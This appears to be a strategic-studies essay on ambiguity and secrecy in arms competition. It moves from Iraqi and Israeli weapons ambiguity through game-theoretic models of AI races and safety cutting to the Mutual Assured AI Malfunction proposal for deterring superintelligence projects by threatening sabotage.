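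Even inside the window, B may prefer inspections, because when B is armed, doubt exposes it to attacks that visible weapons would have prevented. B has to weigh these attacks against the ones that doubt prevents when B is unarmed.

A's message matters when κ is below the window. Opportunists who want information then have a reason to demand inspections, although a tough demand leads B to arm. Doves and hawks both want B to stay unarmed, so both send a friendlier message. If there are too many hawks relative to doves, B stops believing the friendly message and the arrangement collapses.

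### Iraq before 2003 and Israel's undeclared arsenal

Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he seems to have deliberately kept others unsure in both periods. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, someone suggested removing all doubt. He refused because he thought his enemies would then attack. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) describes Iran and a Shiite uprising as the dangers he wanted to deter. His own top commanders learned only months before the 2003 war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

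The United States drew the opposite conclusion from the same doubt. It feared that Iraq was arming, whereas an opportunist would have looked for a weak Iraq to attack. Debs and Monteiro argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made Washington less willing to trust its intelligence agencies to detect a threat in time. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to let United Nations inspectors return, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States invaded the following March and found no weapons of mass destruction.

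The United States attacked a state that turned out to be unarmed, the opposite of the mistake in Baliga and Sjöström's game, where an opportunist attacks a state that turns out to be armed. Iraq's ambiguity may have helped against Iran, but it led to Saddam's overthrow because a stronger country was also watching. Debs and Monteiro put less weight on these audiences, since Saddam had been addressing them for more than a decade before the invasion. They think the underlying problem was that Iraq could not commit itself to not building nuclear weapons, and Washington might not notice in time if it did build them.

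Israel has kept its ambiguity for decades without suffering such an attack. Baliga and Sjöström treat it as a state that has nuclear weapons but stays vague about them, which gives it a deterrent without the sanctions or regional arms race that an open declaration might bring. This may have given its neighbours less reason to build nuclear weapons, but Israel still paid for an arsenal. North Korea also kept its programme ambiguous for a time before testing a nuclear device. During that period, one of its vice ministers told visiting American scientists that Washington might act against his country if they reported that it already had weapons.

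Of these three states, only Iraq used ambiguity in place of actual weapons, and the result was disastrous. But the known cases probably overstate how often this kind of ambiguity fails, though nobody can say by how much. An invasion exposed Iraq's bluff, while a successful bluff might still look like a real arsenal.

### What changes if the strong state fears weapons

Doubt about a weak state's strength protects it from an enemy that wants to exploit its weakness, but endangers it if the enemy wants to destroy its weapons.

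In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, the strong state wants to attack only if its rival has a bomb or is close to one. It is more likely to attack when its intelligence is worse. In one example, where its intelligence is right 80% of the time, the strong state attacks with a probability of 37.5% even when the weak state has built nothing, refuses to open its facilities, and the intelligence correctly reports no bomb. It does so partly because it knows that poor intelligence tempts its rival to build. The weak state would be better off if the strong state's intelligence were more accurate.

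Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, also favour transparency. When a state can see its rival's military investment, the threat of preventive war deters that investment and peace holds. If it cannot see the investment, the rival may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to prevent, and the state may strike without firm evidence. Discussing Iraq, they say war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the cost of preventing it. North Korea escaped invasion because it could do severe damage with conventional weapons.

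Benson and Wen compare ambiguity directly with inspections and also let the strong state pay its rival to disarm. Deterrence by doubt still works, but only under narrow conditions. The strong state must be worried enough to want to attack a rival it knows to be armed and highly motivated, but not enough to attack when it is unsure. Weapons must be worth building even for a government that expects to fight, and a highly motivated government must value having them even more. Benson and Wen suggest that India may have been such a case before its 1998 nuclear test.

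In most of the other conditions Benson and Wen consider, ambiguity brings at least as much fighting and arming as inspections do. Inspections also make payments more likely, because the strong state knows what it is buying. However, these comparisons are based on counting regions on a diagram, and many real states could fall into a small region. The disagreement with Baliga and Sjöström comes partly from the set-up of Benson and Wen's game, in which the strong state never gains by attacking an unarmed rival. A state that can prove it has no weapons is therefore safe, which removes the main reason for hiding weakness.

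More information does not always help. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another state's nuclear programme imperfectly and waits to attack until the programme seems close to success. In this model, better monitoring, or measures that delay the programme, may encourage proliferation instead of reducing it.

Much therefore depends on which mistake Washington and Beijing each expect the other to make. A government that fears others will exploit its weakness has reason to hide it, while one that fears a preventive strike has reason to show that it is not building anything dangerous. A government with both fears, like Saddam Hussein's, has no safe policy.

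### Applying the game to US and Chinese AI

China has nuclear weapons and the world's largest navy, so Washington would not attack simply because Chinese targeting software turned out to be poor. Having a weakness exposed would be less dangerous for China than for B, so China has less reason to hide weakness or to arm in response to it. The game fits better in a narrower setting, such as the waters around Taiwan, where either side might take more risks if it knew that the other's autonomous drones did not work.

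Both countries also hide what they have, and both are building weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, A's weapons are fixed and its only military choice is whether to attack, but a real rival can respond to doubt by arming. Suppose American planners see a 30% chance that China has a drone swarm able to overwhelm their ships. The swarm would cause a loss of 100, and an effective defence costs 20. The expected loss without the defence is 30, so they buy it. If China has no swarm, it has saved the cost of building one, but its ambiguity has led the United States to buy a defence it would have skipped had it known.

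The American purchase may in turn worry China, especially if the same sensors and drones can be used to attack. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, find a similar problem when a state seeking nuclear weapons arms because it fears an attack by a nuclear power, which attacks because it fears that the state is armed. Between two large powers, escalating spending is more likely than an attack, since war would do both of them so much harm.

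AI investment also earns commercial returns, whatever the rival believes. B stops investing when doubt keeps the risk of attack low enough, but a company does not stop building data centres because the Chinese or American military feels safer. Suppose that B's programme, which costs 8 in the earlier example, also earns 3 in civilian markets. Its net cost is then 5, so B gains by investing whenever the chance of attack is above 25%. Even if B always invests, it ends up armed only half the time, and the chance of attack is still about 31%. B therefore always invests, and doubt no longer reduces arming. If the commercial return were above 8, B would invest even if it had no enemies.

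This objection is strongest for chips, data centres and general-purpose models. It is weaker for software that coordinates an attack by hundreds of drones, which has few civilian customers. A government could in principle let its companies build the civilian technology but hold back on the attack software. But the civilian investment would make that software cheaper to develop, and a low cost is one of the conditions under which inspections work better than keeping a rival unsure.

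The game also assumes that an armed state has a reason to stay silent. B hides its weapons because showing them would make A think B was crazy and attack. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to fear this reaction to most military AI. China displayed its Atlas drone swarm, and Hegseth talks openly about buying attack drones by the million. If states show their strong systems, rivals may take silence as a sign of weakness, and ambiguity would then fail to deter them. An attempt to build superintelligence could be an exception, since revealing it might provoke sabotage.

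There is also little doubt that both countries are building military AI, and for many kinds of system q is already close to one. But a rival cannot judge how well these systems work, and the game leaves this out because countries in it are either armed or unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström also compare doubt with perfect inspections, but no inspector could yet certify what a military's software can do. Some doubt about AI would remain even if both governments wanted to remove it.

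### What would have to be true

For a government to keep a rival unsure instead of building a capability, the capability would have to be mainly military and expensive, so that not building it would save money. The rival would have to be willing to take advantage if it knew the capability didn't exist, but not so afraid of it that it attacked or bought countermeasures. The rival would also need good reason to think the capability might exist. In practice, that requires a research programme real enough to keep foreign intelligence agencies unsure, so the government could spend less but would still have to spend something.

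Silence would also have to look normal whether or not a military had the capability. Secret countermeasures come closest to this. For example, a military might know how to make an enemy's drones mistake decoys for ships, but it would never reveal this because the enemy could then retrain its models. If the enemy thought such a trick likely enough, it might hesitate to rely on its drones, even if the trick did not work or did not exist.

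That hesitation could let the defending government develop fewer countermeasures, and it might discourage an attack in the meantime. But it would not necessarily lead the attacker to arm less, since the attacker could respond by collecting more data, training its models against decoys and adding a second type of sensor. The defender would then save money while the attacker spent more, unless the attacker decided that no improvement it could afford would make its drones reliable and stopped investing in them.

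## What secrecy about progress does to a technology race

Doubt about a weak state's weapons may protect it from attack, but doubt about a rival's progress also affects how carefully states build. If two states are racing for a dangerous technology, each can go faster by cutting back on testing and safeguards. A government that knows its rival is far behind can take its time, while one that knows its rival is close may take more risks to stay ahead. Whether secrecy makes the race safer depends on which effect is larger, and formal models give different answers.

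### When the leader always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

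A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, all capabilities are public. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

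| Enmity and µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, because a team that does not know its own strength cannot tell whether extra risk would help it win. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, as the first row shows. Armstrong and colleagues also point out this exception to the warning in the paper's summary that danger increases the more teams know.

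The reason is that secrecy changes which teams take risks. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, so the winner will have cut safety only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when its nearest rival is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that two teams are both weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close in capability.

### Adding luck to the race

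Real research races depend partly on luck, and a slightly stronger laboratory can lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, therefore gave the weaker state some chance of winning. A state with capability x and safety level s has performance k = x − s, and its chance of beating a rival is

Pr(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

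The number m is decisiveness, or how far a small lead settles the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the older model. The payoffs are also the same, with enmity now written η, so state i expects

sᵢ·Pr(i wins) + (1 − η)·sⱼ·Pr(j wins)

If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the same safety level, µ/(2η[F(µ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is lower. F(c) is the probability that a state's capability plus luck falls below c. If each knows its own capability, stronger states choose more safety, because they expect to be ahead and have room to be safer. In a fully decisive race, a state with capability x chooses x/(1 + η), again capped at 1.

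If all capabilities are public, the two states' safety levels depend on the capability gap between them, Δ. There is no simple formula for most values of m, but in a fully decisive race the leader's safety level is Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's level is 1 − η times the leader's.

### A wide gap and a narrow one

Suppose the race is fully decisive, η is 0.9, the leader's capability is 1, and its rival's is either 0.2 or 0.9.

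| | Rival far behind (0.2) | Rival close (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Leader's safety if each knows only its own capability | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Leader's safety if both capabilities are public | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Risk of disaster under secrecy | 47% | 47% |
| Risk of disaster under publicity | 11% | 89% |

Under secrecy, the leader cannot tell whether its rival is close or far behind, so it behaves the same way in either case. If progress is public, the leader can slow down when its rival is far behind, but it drops nearly all its precautions when the rival is close. For this leader, publicity is safer than secrecy only if the gap is more than about 0.47.

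In the close race, the leader gives up its whole advantage to reach a safety level of 0.11. Its performance is then 1 − 0.11, or 0.89, the same as that of its rival, which has a safety level of only 0.01. The rival gains nothing by cutting safety further, because its own technology would have only a 1% chance of working if it won. If it lost, the leader's technology would have an 11% chance of working, though the rival values that success at only a tenth of its own.

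Both results are less extreme when the race is less decisive. If m is 5, the same payoffs give a 22% risk under publicity when the rival is far behind and 55% when it is close. Close rivals are more careful because cutting safety adds less to their chance of winning. In the uneven race, the danger increases because the laggard, which takes more risks, sometimes wins.

Averaging over all possible pairs of states, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information becomes riskier once decisiveness (m) passes 6, though this threshold depends on the settings. At the same settings, the older model's formulas for a fully decisive race give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private, so the extra risk from public information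 fades at that extreme, but it remains when µ is higher.

How secrecy compares with publicity depends on how much capability, rather than luck, decides the race. When capabilities are public, close rivals know exactly how much a little more speed is worth. If luck matters more, that speed is worth less, and they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly because they do not know whether the race is close.

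Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, which fits a competition in which both militaries deploy what they build. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the danger comes from its rival. When nobody knows any capability and η is 0.9, giving the winner's and loser's carelessness equal weight can reduce safety by up to 45%.

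### What earlier races show

The atomic bomb project suggests that decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to greater decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

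Two later races show how information affected the pace. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had not pursued its own programme urgently, launched a satellite four months later. Public evidence of a close race made the country that was behind speed up. In the missile race of the same years, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest publicity about the Soviet arsenal might have slowed this race.

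Both cases are better evidence of haste than of neglected safety, so neither tests the models closely. The missile race also involved deception, which the models leave out. When a rival half believes a boast, the boast can spur it to catch up, and is therefore worse than either silence or the truth.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, each state chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. Information about capabilities can therefore alarm or reassure a state, but it cannot help two states hold back together. Two models from 2026 allow for joint restraint, and transparency is more useful in them.

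In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research, and each can threaten to race if it sees the other go faster. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

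Hidden progress weakens this threat. A firm that develops new systems internally can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out and responds. In one set of values from the paper, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the danger is also constant at 0.75 whenever technology is ahead of safety, keeping pace is worth 0.40 to each firm. Secretly racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, but close to 0.44 if the rival takes very long to notice. The arrangement holds only if the delay is below about 0.27 of the model's time units. If the danger is 0.9, racing is less attractive, so the firms can tolerate a delay of about 0.61.

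At these values, if the danger is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain mutual restraint no matter how quickly they detect cheating. If it is 1 or more, they can sustain it no matter how slow detection is. Transparency matters most between these levels. Even with a short detection delay, though, both firms may race if each expects the other to, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

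In the example above, publicity was most dangerous when the two states were almost level, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the two firms start exactly level and quick detection helps them hold back. Publicity about a narrow gap is therefore most dangerous when neither side can respond to the other's restraint, for example because one final effort will decide the race.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Stopping first is unattractive because the firm falls behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, continues to create danger for both. When news travels faster, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although each firm would rather stop second.

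Faster detection can at first make things worse if each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. Each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to go first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is worthwhile again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm between two governments that half trust each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and their earlier interactions with rivals. They took fewer risks when the maximum danger to themselves was high, at 90%. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only suggestive. But if falling behind makes a government reckless, publicity about a wide gap may calm only the leading country.

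### Which race military AI resembles

Whether a lead is wide or narrow depends on how much time a state could save by cutting safety. In the two older models, one unit of capability equals the advantage a state would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose the American lead is nine months, the middle of Scharre's 2025 estimate for the leading laboratories. If dropping every precaution would save two years, the gap is 0.375. With η at 0.9, a leader in a fully decisive, public race would then choose a safety level of about 0.42. If dropping every precaution would save six months, the gap is 1.5 and the leader would take every precaution.

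The lead between laboratories may also be a poor guide to the lead between militaries, which depends more on adoption. China's secrecy makes the military gap harder to estimate, and it could be smaller than the laboratory gap or even reversed for some systems. Neither country fully knows its own strength either, because software that performs well in exercises may fail against an enemy that is trying to deceive it. Military AI therefore falls between the case in which each state knows its own capability and the case in which no one knows any state's capability.

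Small leads in adopting military AI probably have little effect on the outcome. Armed forces compete over many different systems, and a better planning tool does not guarantee better drones. Rivals can also use the leader's technology, as when Chinese military researchers used American models to train defence systems. If small leads do matter little, decisiveness is low and Emery-Xu and colleagues' result favours openness. This argument is weaker for systems that fight each other directly. In a battle near Taiwan, software that reacted slightly faster might win a whole engagement, which would give both sides a strong reason to skip tests.

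A race to superintelligence could be much more decisive. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft of the same model, argues that the existing gap would matter more if progress came from adding computing power to known methods. Luck would matter more if success depended on finding a new algorithm. Leads would also compound if better AI sped up the research that produces the next version, though a rival that could copy the results might still catch up. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. That is close to the narrow-gap example, in which both sides drop nearly all precautions. The case for keeping progress secret is strongest here, unless each side can see the other slow down and respond in time.

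The models also assume that a disaster harms both countries equally. That assumption fits a loss of control over superintelligence, or a malfunction that starts a nuclear war. It fits a faulty targeting program less well, since the military that fields it may lose its own troops or aircraft while its rival loses nothing. A government that suffers most of the harm from its own carelessness has more reason to test properly, whatever it knows about its rival. But a rival that expects to escape the harm has less reason to slow down in return, which weakens the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

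Governments choose what to reveal, but Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the amount of information as fixed, a limitation they acknowledge. A state with a large lead might want to advertise it so that its rival gives up, while a state with a narrow lead has reason to stay quiet. The rival might then take silence as a sign that the race is close and speed up, which the secrecy was meant to prevent. Racing may itself increase secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues expect, and make it harder for Washington and Beijing to cooperate on safety research.

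A government might try to reveal how carefully it tests its systems while hiding how well they perform. Its rival would then have some evidence of restraint without learning exactly how close the race is. This is difficult because a convincing test record also shows what a system can do and where it fails. An outside evaluator could see the record and report only whether development had stayed within agreed limits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which evaluators track internal progress before a model's release. Two rival militaries would first have to agree on which evaluator to give access to.

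## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Two governments that cannot agree on an outside evaluator could instead threaten each other's projects. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known such proposal, each state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Nobody has said exactly what would trigger sabotage, and the proposal's defenders think some vagueness helps.

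### How the threat would work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. If the state lost control of the system, the system might destroy the rivals too. Rivals therefore have reason to stop a superintelligence project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

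Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) the default condition because they think states already have the motive and the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even in calm times. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

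The proposal describes an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. The lower steps are deterrence by denial, or convincing a rival that its project will fail, while the top step is deterrence by punishment, or making the rival worse off even if the project succeeds.

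The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear form of mutual deterrence, which rests on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works differently, because a state would act while the rival's project was still unfinished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why it would have to. The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, and compares it with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize V is large enough:

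V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the attacker's loss from striking, and D is the destruction that follows if the strike fails. With I = 10 and D = 100, V must exceed about 22 if π is 0.9, but 1,000 if π is 0.1. Missiles that would survive an attack lower π, so a state that has them can safely wait. The loser of the AI race has no comparable protection, because the winner dominates it in every field and, if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser shares the disaster. A threat to respond afterwards is therefore a weak deterrent, and a state that waits for certainty may wait too long.

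To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear which steps they would take and in what order, to keep discussing which projects alarm them, and to adopt transparency and verification measures. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes that supporters of MAIM might have to accept data centres built away from military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and cybersecurity weak enough for rivals to monitor the projects. Few governments worried about technology theft would welcome weaker cybersecurity.

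### Clear lines and vague ones

Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help. But they say a threat doesn't need a precise trigger, and they list ambiguity among the tools of deterrence. Ambiguity may work better or worse than clarity, depending on how much the rival stands to lose.

Suppose a state can push a project to any scale x between 0 and 1, and gains 10x from doing so. If it crosses its rival's line, it keeps the gain but loses L. If it knows the line is at 0.75, it can stop there and gain 7.5, or go on to 1 and net 10 − L. It stops if L is more than 2.5.

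Now suppose it knows only that the line lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every point equally likely. The line is still at 0.75 on average. For any scale x in that range, the chance of having crossed the line is 2x − 1, so the project is worth

10x − L(2x − 1)

With L = 8, that comes to 5 at a scale of 0.5, 3.5 at 0.75 and 2 at full scale, so the state stops at 0.5. With L = 4, it comes to 5, 5.5 and 6 at the same scales, so the state proceeds to full scale.

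| Loss from crossing the line | Line known to be at 0.75 | Line anywhere from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 8 | Stops at 0.75 | Stops at 0.5 |
| L = 4 | Stops at 0.75 | Goes to 1 |
| L = 2 | Goes to 1 | Goes to 1 |

A vague line therefore restrains the state more than a clear one when the penalty is heavy, but fails when the penalty is light. In this example, a clear line needs a penalty worth a quarter of the full prize, while a vague line needs one worth half. This is a problem for MAIM because the prize may be enormous. If the state gained 20x instead of 10x, a penalty of 8 would still hold it at a clear line of 0.75, but the state would ignore the vague line.

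A vague line can also fail more violently. When L is 4, the state is certain to cross, and its rival must then attack or abandon the threat. If the line is clear and the penalty is the same, the state stops and nobody attacks. Even when a vague line works, the state stops at 0.5, though its rival might have tolerated 0.9. Because AI is dual-use, some of the work the state gives up may have been civilian research that threatened nobody.

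If more states threatened a light penalty, the total penalty would be heavier. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes extending MAIM to several countries. If two rivals each threatened a loss of 4 and kept their lines vague, the state in the example would face the same expected loss as from one rival threatening 8, and would stop at 0.5. But the state would then have to satisfy two governments, either of which might attack by mistake.

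The example also treats the project as a single decision, whereas AI developers advance in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, China may never find a step that seems worth a fight, which they call the "salami slicing" problem. Each unanswered step also makes the threat less credible. Suppose American officials think there is an even chance that China is bluffing, and that otherwise its red line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If they reach 0.9 and China has done nothing, they should put the chance that the threat is real at about 17%.

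Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can clarify vague lines by talking and, if talks fail, can use an early, limited act of sabotage to warn the rival that it has gone too far. Delaney, collecting arguments on both sides, compares the situation to Russian aircraft flying near NATO's borders. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO member shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would shoot.

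Hendrycks and Khoja also point to cyberattacks. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Like the long peace over Taiwan, this is weak evidence, because a rival may have had other reasons for restraint. They also make a comparison with law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain people without a precise definition. But courts give such words meaning over many cases, and two rival states have no such court.

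Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity but accept that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations. A vague line is useful only if the rival can tell from it roughly which activities are dangerous, as it can from "somewhere between 0.5 and 1" in the example.

### The warning to Iraq in January 1991

Shortly before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush made a deliberately unspecific threat to Saddam Hussein, who had chemical and biological weapons. The threat was in a letter dated 5 January 1991, which the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to deliver. An earlier version reached the news media, so the president's press secretary released the final text on 12 January (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*).

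Bush wrote that he wanted to "eliminate any uncertainty or ambiguity" about the American position. He was clear that Iraq had to leave Kuwait completely and without conditions. He also warned Saddam not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and said Washington would hold him personally responsible for terrorism against any coalition country. Bush threatened Saddam and Iraq with "a terrible price" for such acts but did not say what it would be.

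Iraq committed two of these three acts. It did not use chemical or biological weapons, but *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) reports that its special forces set fires throughout the Kuwaiti oil fields and that Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

Bush's letter threatened the same unspecified punishment for all three acts, so the letter alone cannot explain why Iraq heeded only the warning against using chemical and biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker had added a specific penalty to that warning alone when he met Aziz. He said that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait. He also deliberately left the impression that the United States might use nuclear weapons, although Bush had privately ruled that out in December.

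Historians disagree about whether even this threat mattered. The head of Iraqi military intelligence later said that Saddam held back because he was convinced of nuclear retaliation. *Captured Documents*, the Washington Institute's summary of talks about records seized after the 2003 invasion, lists this as the most widely accepted of three explanations. Sagan is suspicious of the Iraqi accounts because Saddam could win sympathy abroad as a victim of nuclear threats, and would look better to his commanders for sparing the Iraqi people than for fearing for his own position.

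The captured records have not settled the question. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013) concludes from them that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in Iraq's decision not to use such weapons against Israeli targets. A book chapter, *Iraq versus the United States*, finds that Iraqi leaders considered a nuclear attack possible and prepared for one in case they had misjudged the American threshold for nuclear use. These findings may be compatible, because a government can prepare for a strike even if the danger of one does not determine its policy.

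The Iraq episode is only a partial precedent for MAIM. Bush named the forbidden acts and left the response vague, whereas a vague red line leaves the forbidden act itself uncertain. Iraq's mixed record gives little support to the idea that an unnamed penalty deters on its own. It is more consistent with the view that threats must be paired with reassurance, since Baker's threat left Saddam something to save. By contrast, a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence may think it has nothing left to lose by racing.

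Sagan also describes a danger for the government that makes the threat, which he calls the commitment trap. A leader who has threatened a response will lose credibility by not carrying it out, and may therefore order an attack he would otherwise have avoided. Even a vague threat can have this effect. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles arrived, he told his advisers he should have said he didn't care, but having objected, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. A president who had hinted at sabotaging a Chinese AI project could feel the same pressure, with much less certainty about what China had built.

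A bluff is also hard to repeat. Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons. Sagan therefore expects later presidents to make more explicit threats so that they do not seem to be bluffing again.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to do what the threat is meant to prevent without crossing a line the threatening state has set. That state must be able to monitor the line, explain it clearly, and show both the means and the will to respond. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the rival must care about costs and benefits. In MIRI's view, MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a clear line that states can monitor.

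A red line at fully automated AI research may come too late. MIRI warns that such research could produce a dangerous system before a foreign government noticed and reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines, with a wider margin, if the time proved shorter. But developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that MAIM underestimates the difficulty.

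Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, yet it needs the threat to obtain inspections. It might instead have to threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That could work while laboratories are easy to spy on, though each discovered intrusion gives them a reason to tighten security.

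Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. In tabletop exercises that MIRI's author joined, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game face no real consequences for escalating.

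To show the effect of sabotage that only delays a project, the example can be changed so that sabotage destroys a share d of the project's value instead of imposing a fixed penalty. With a vague line, the state's best scale is then (1 + d)/(4d), up to a maximum of 1. If sabotage destroys everything, the state stops at 0.5. If it destroys half, the state goes to 0.75 and accepts an even chance of attack. If it destroys a third or less, the state chooses the full scale of 1. A clear line at 0.75 would still keep the state at 0.75 as long as sabotage destroyed more than a quarter of the project's value.

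In this example, the threat of total destruction deters the state only because it can keep a valuable project by stopping early. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that halting AI development would leave a state about as badly off as a successful attack, because it loses the programme either way. If a project had no value until it produced superintelligence, a state would risk little beyond its investment by trying to build it.

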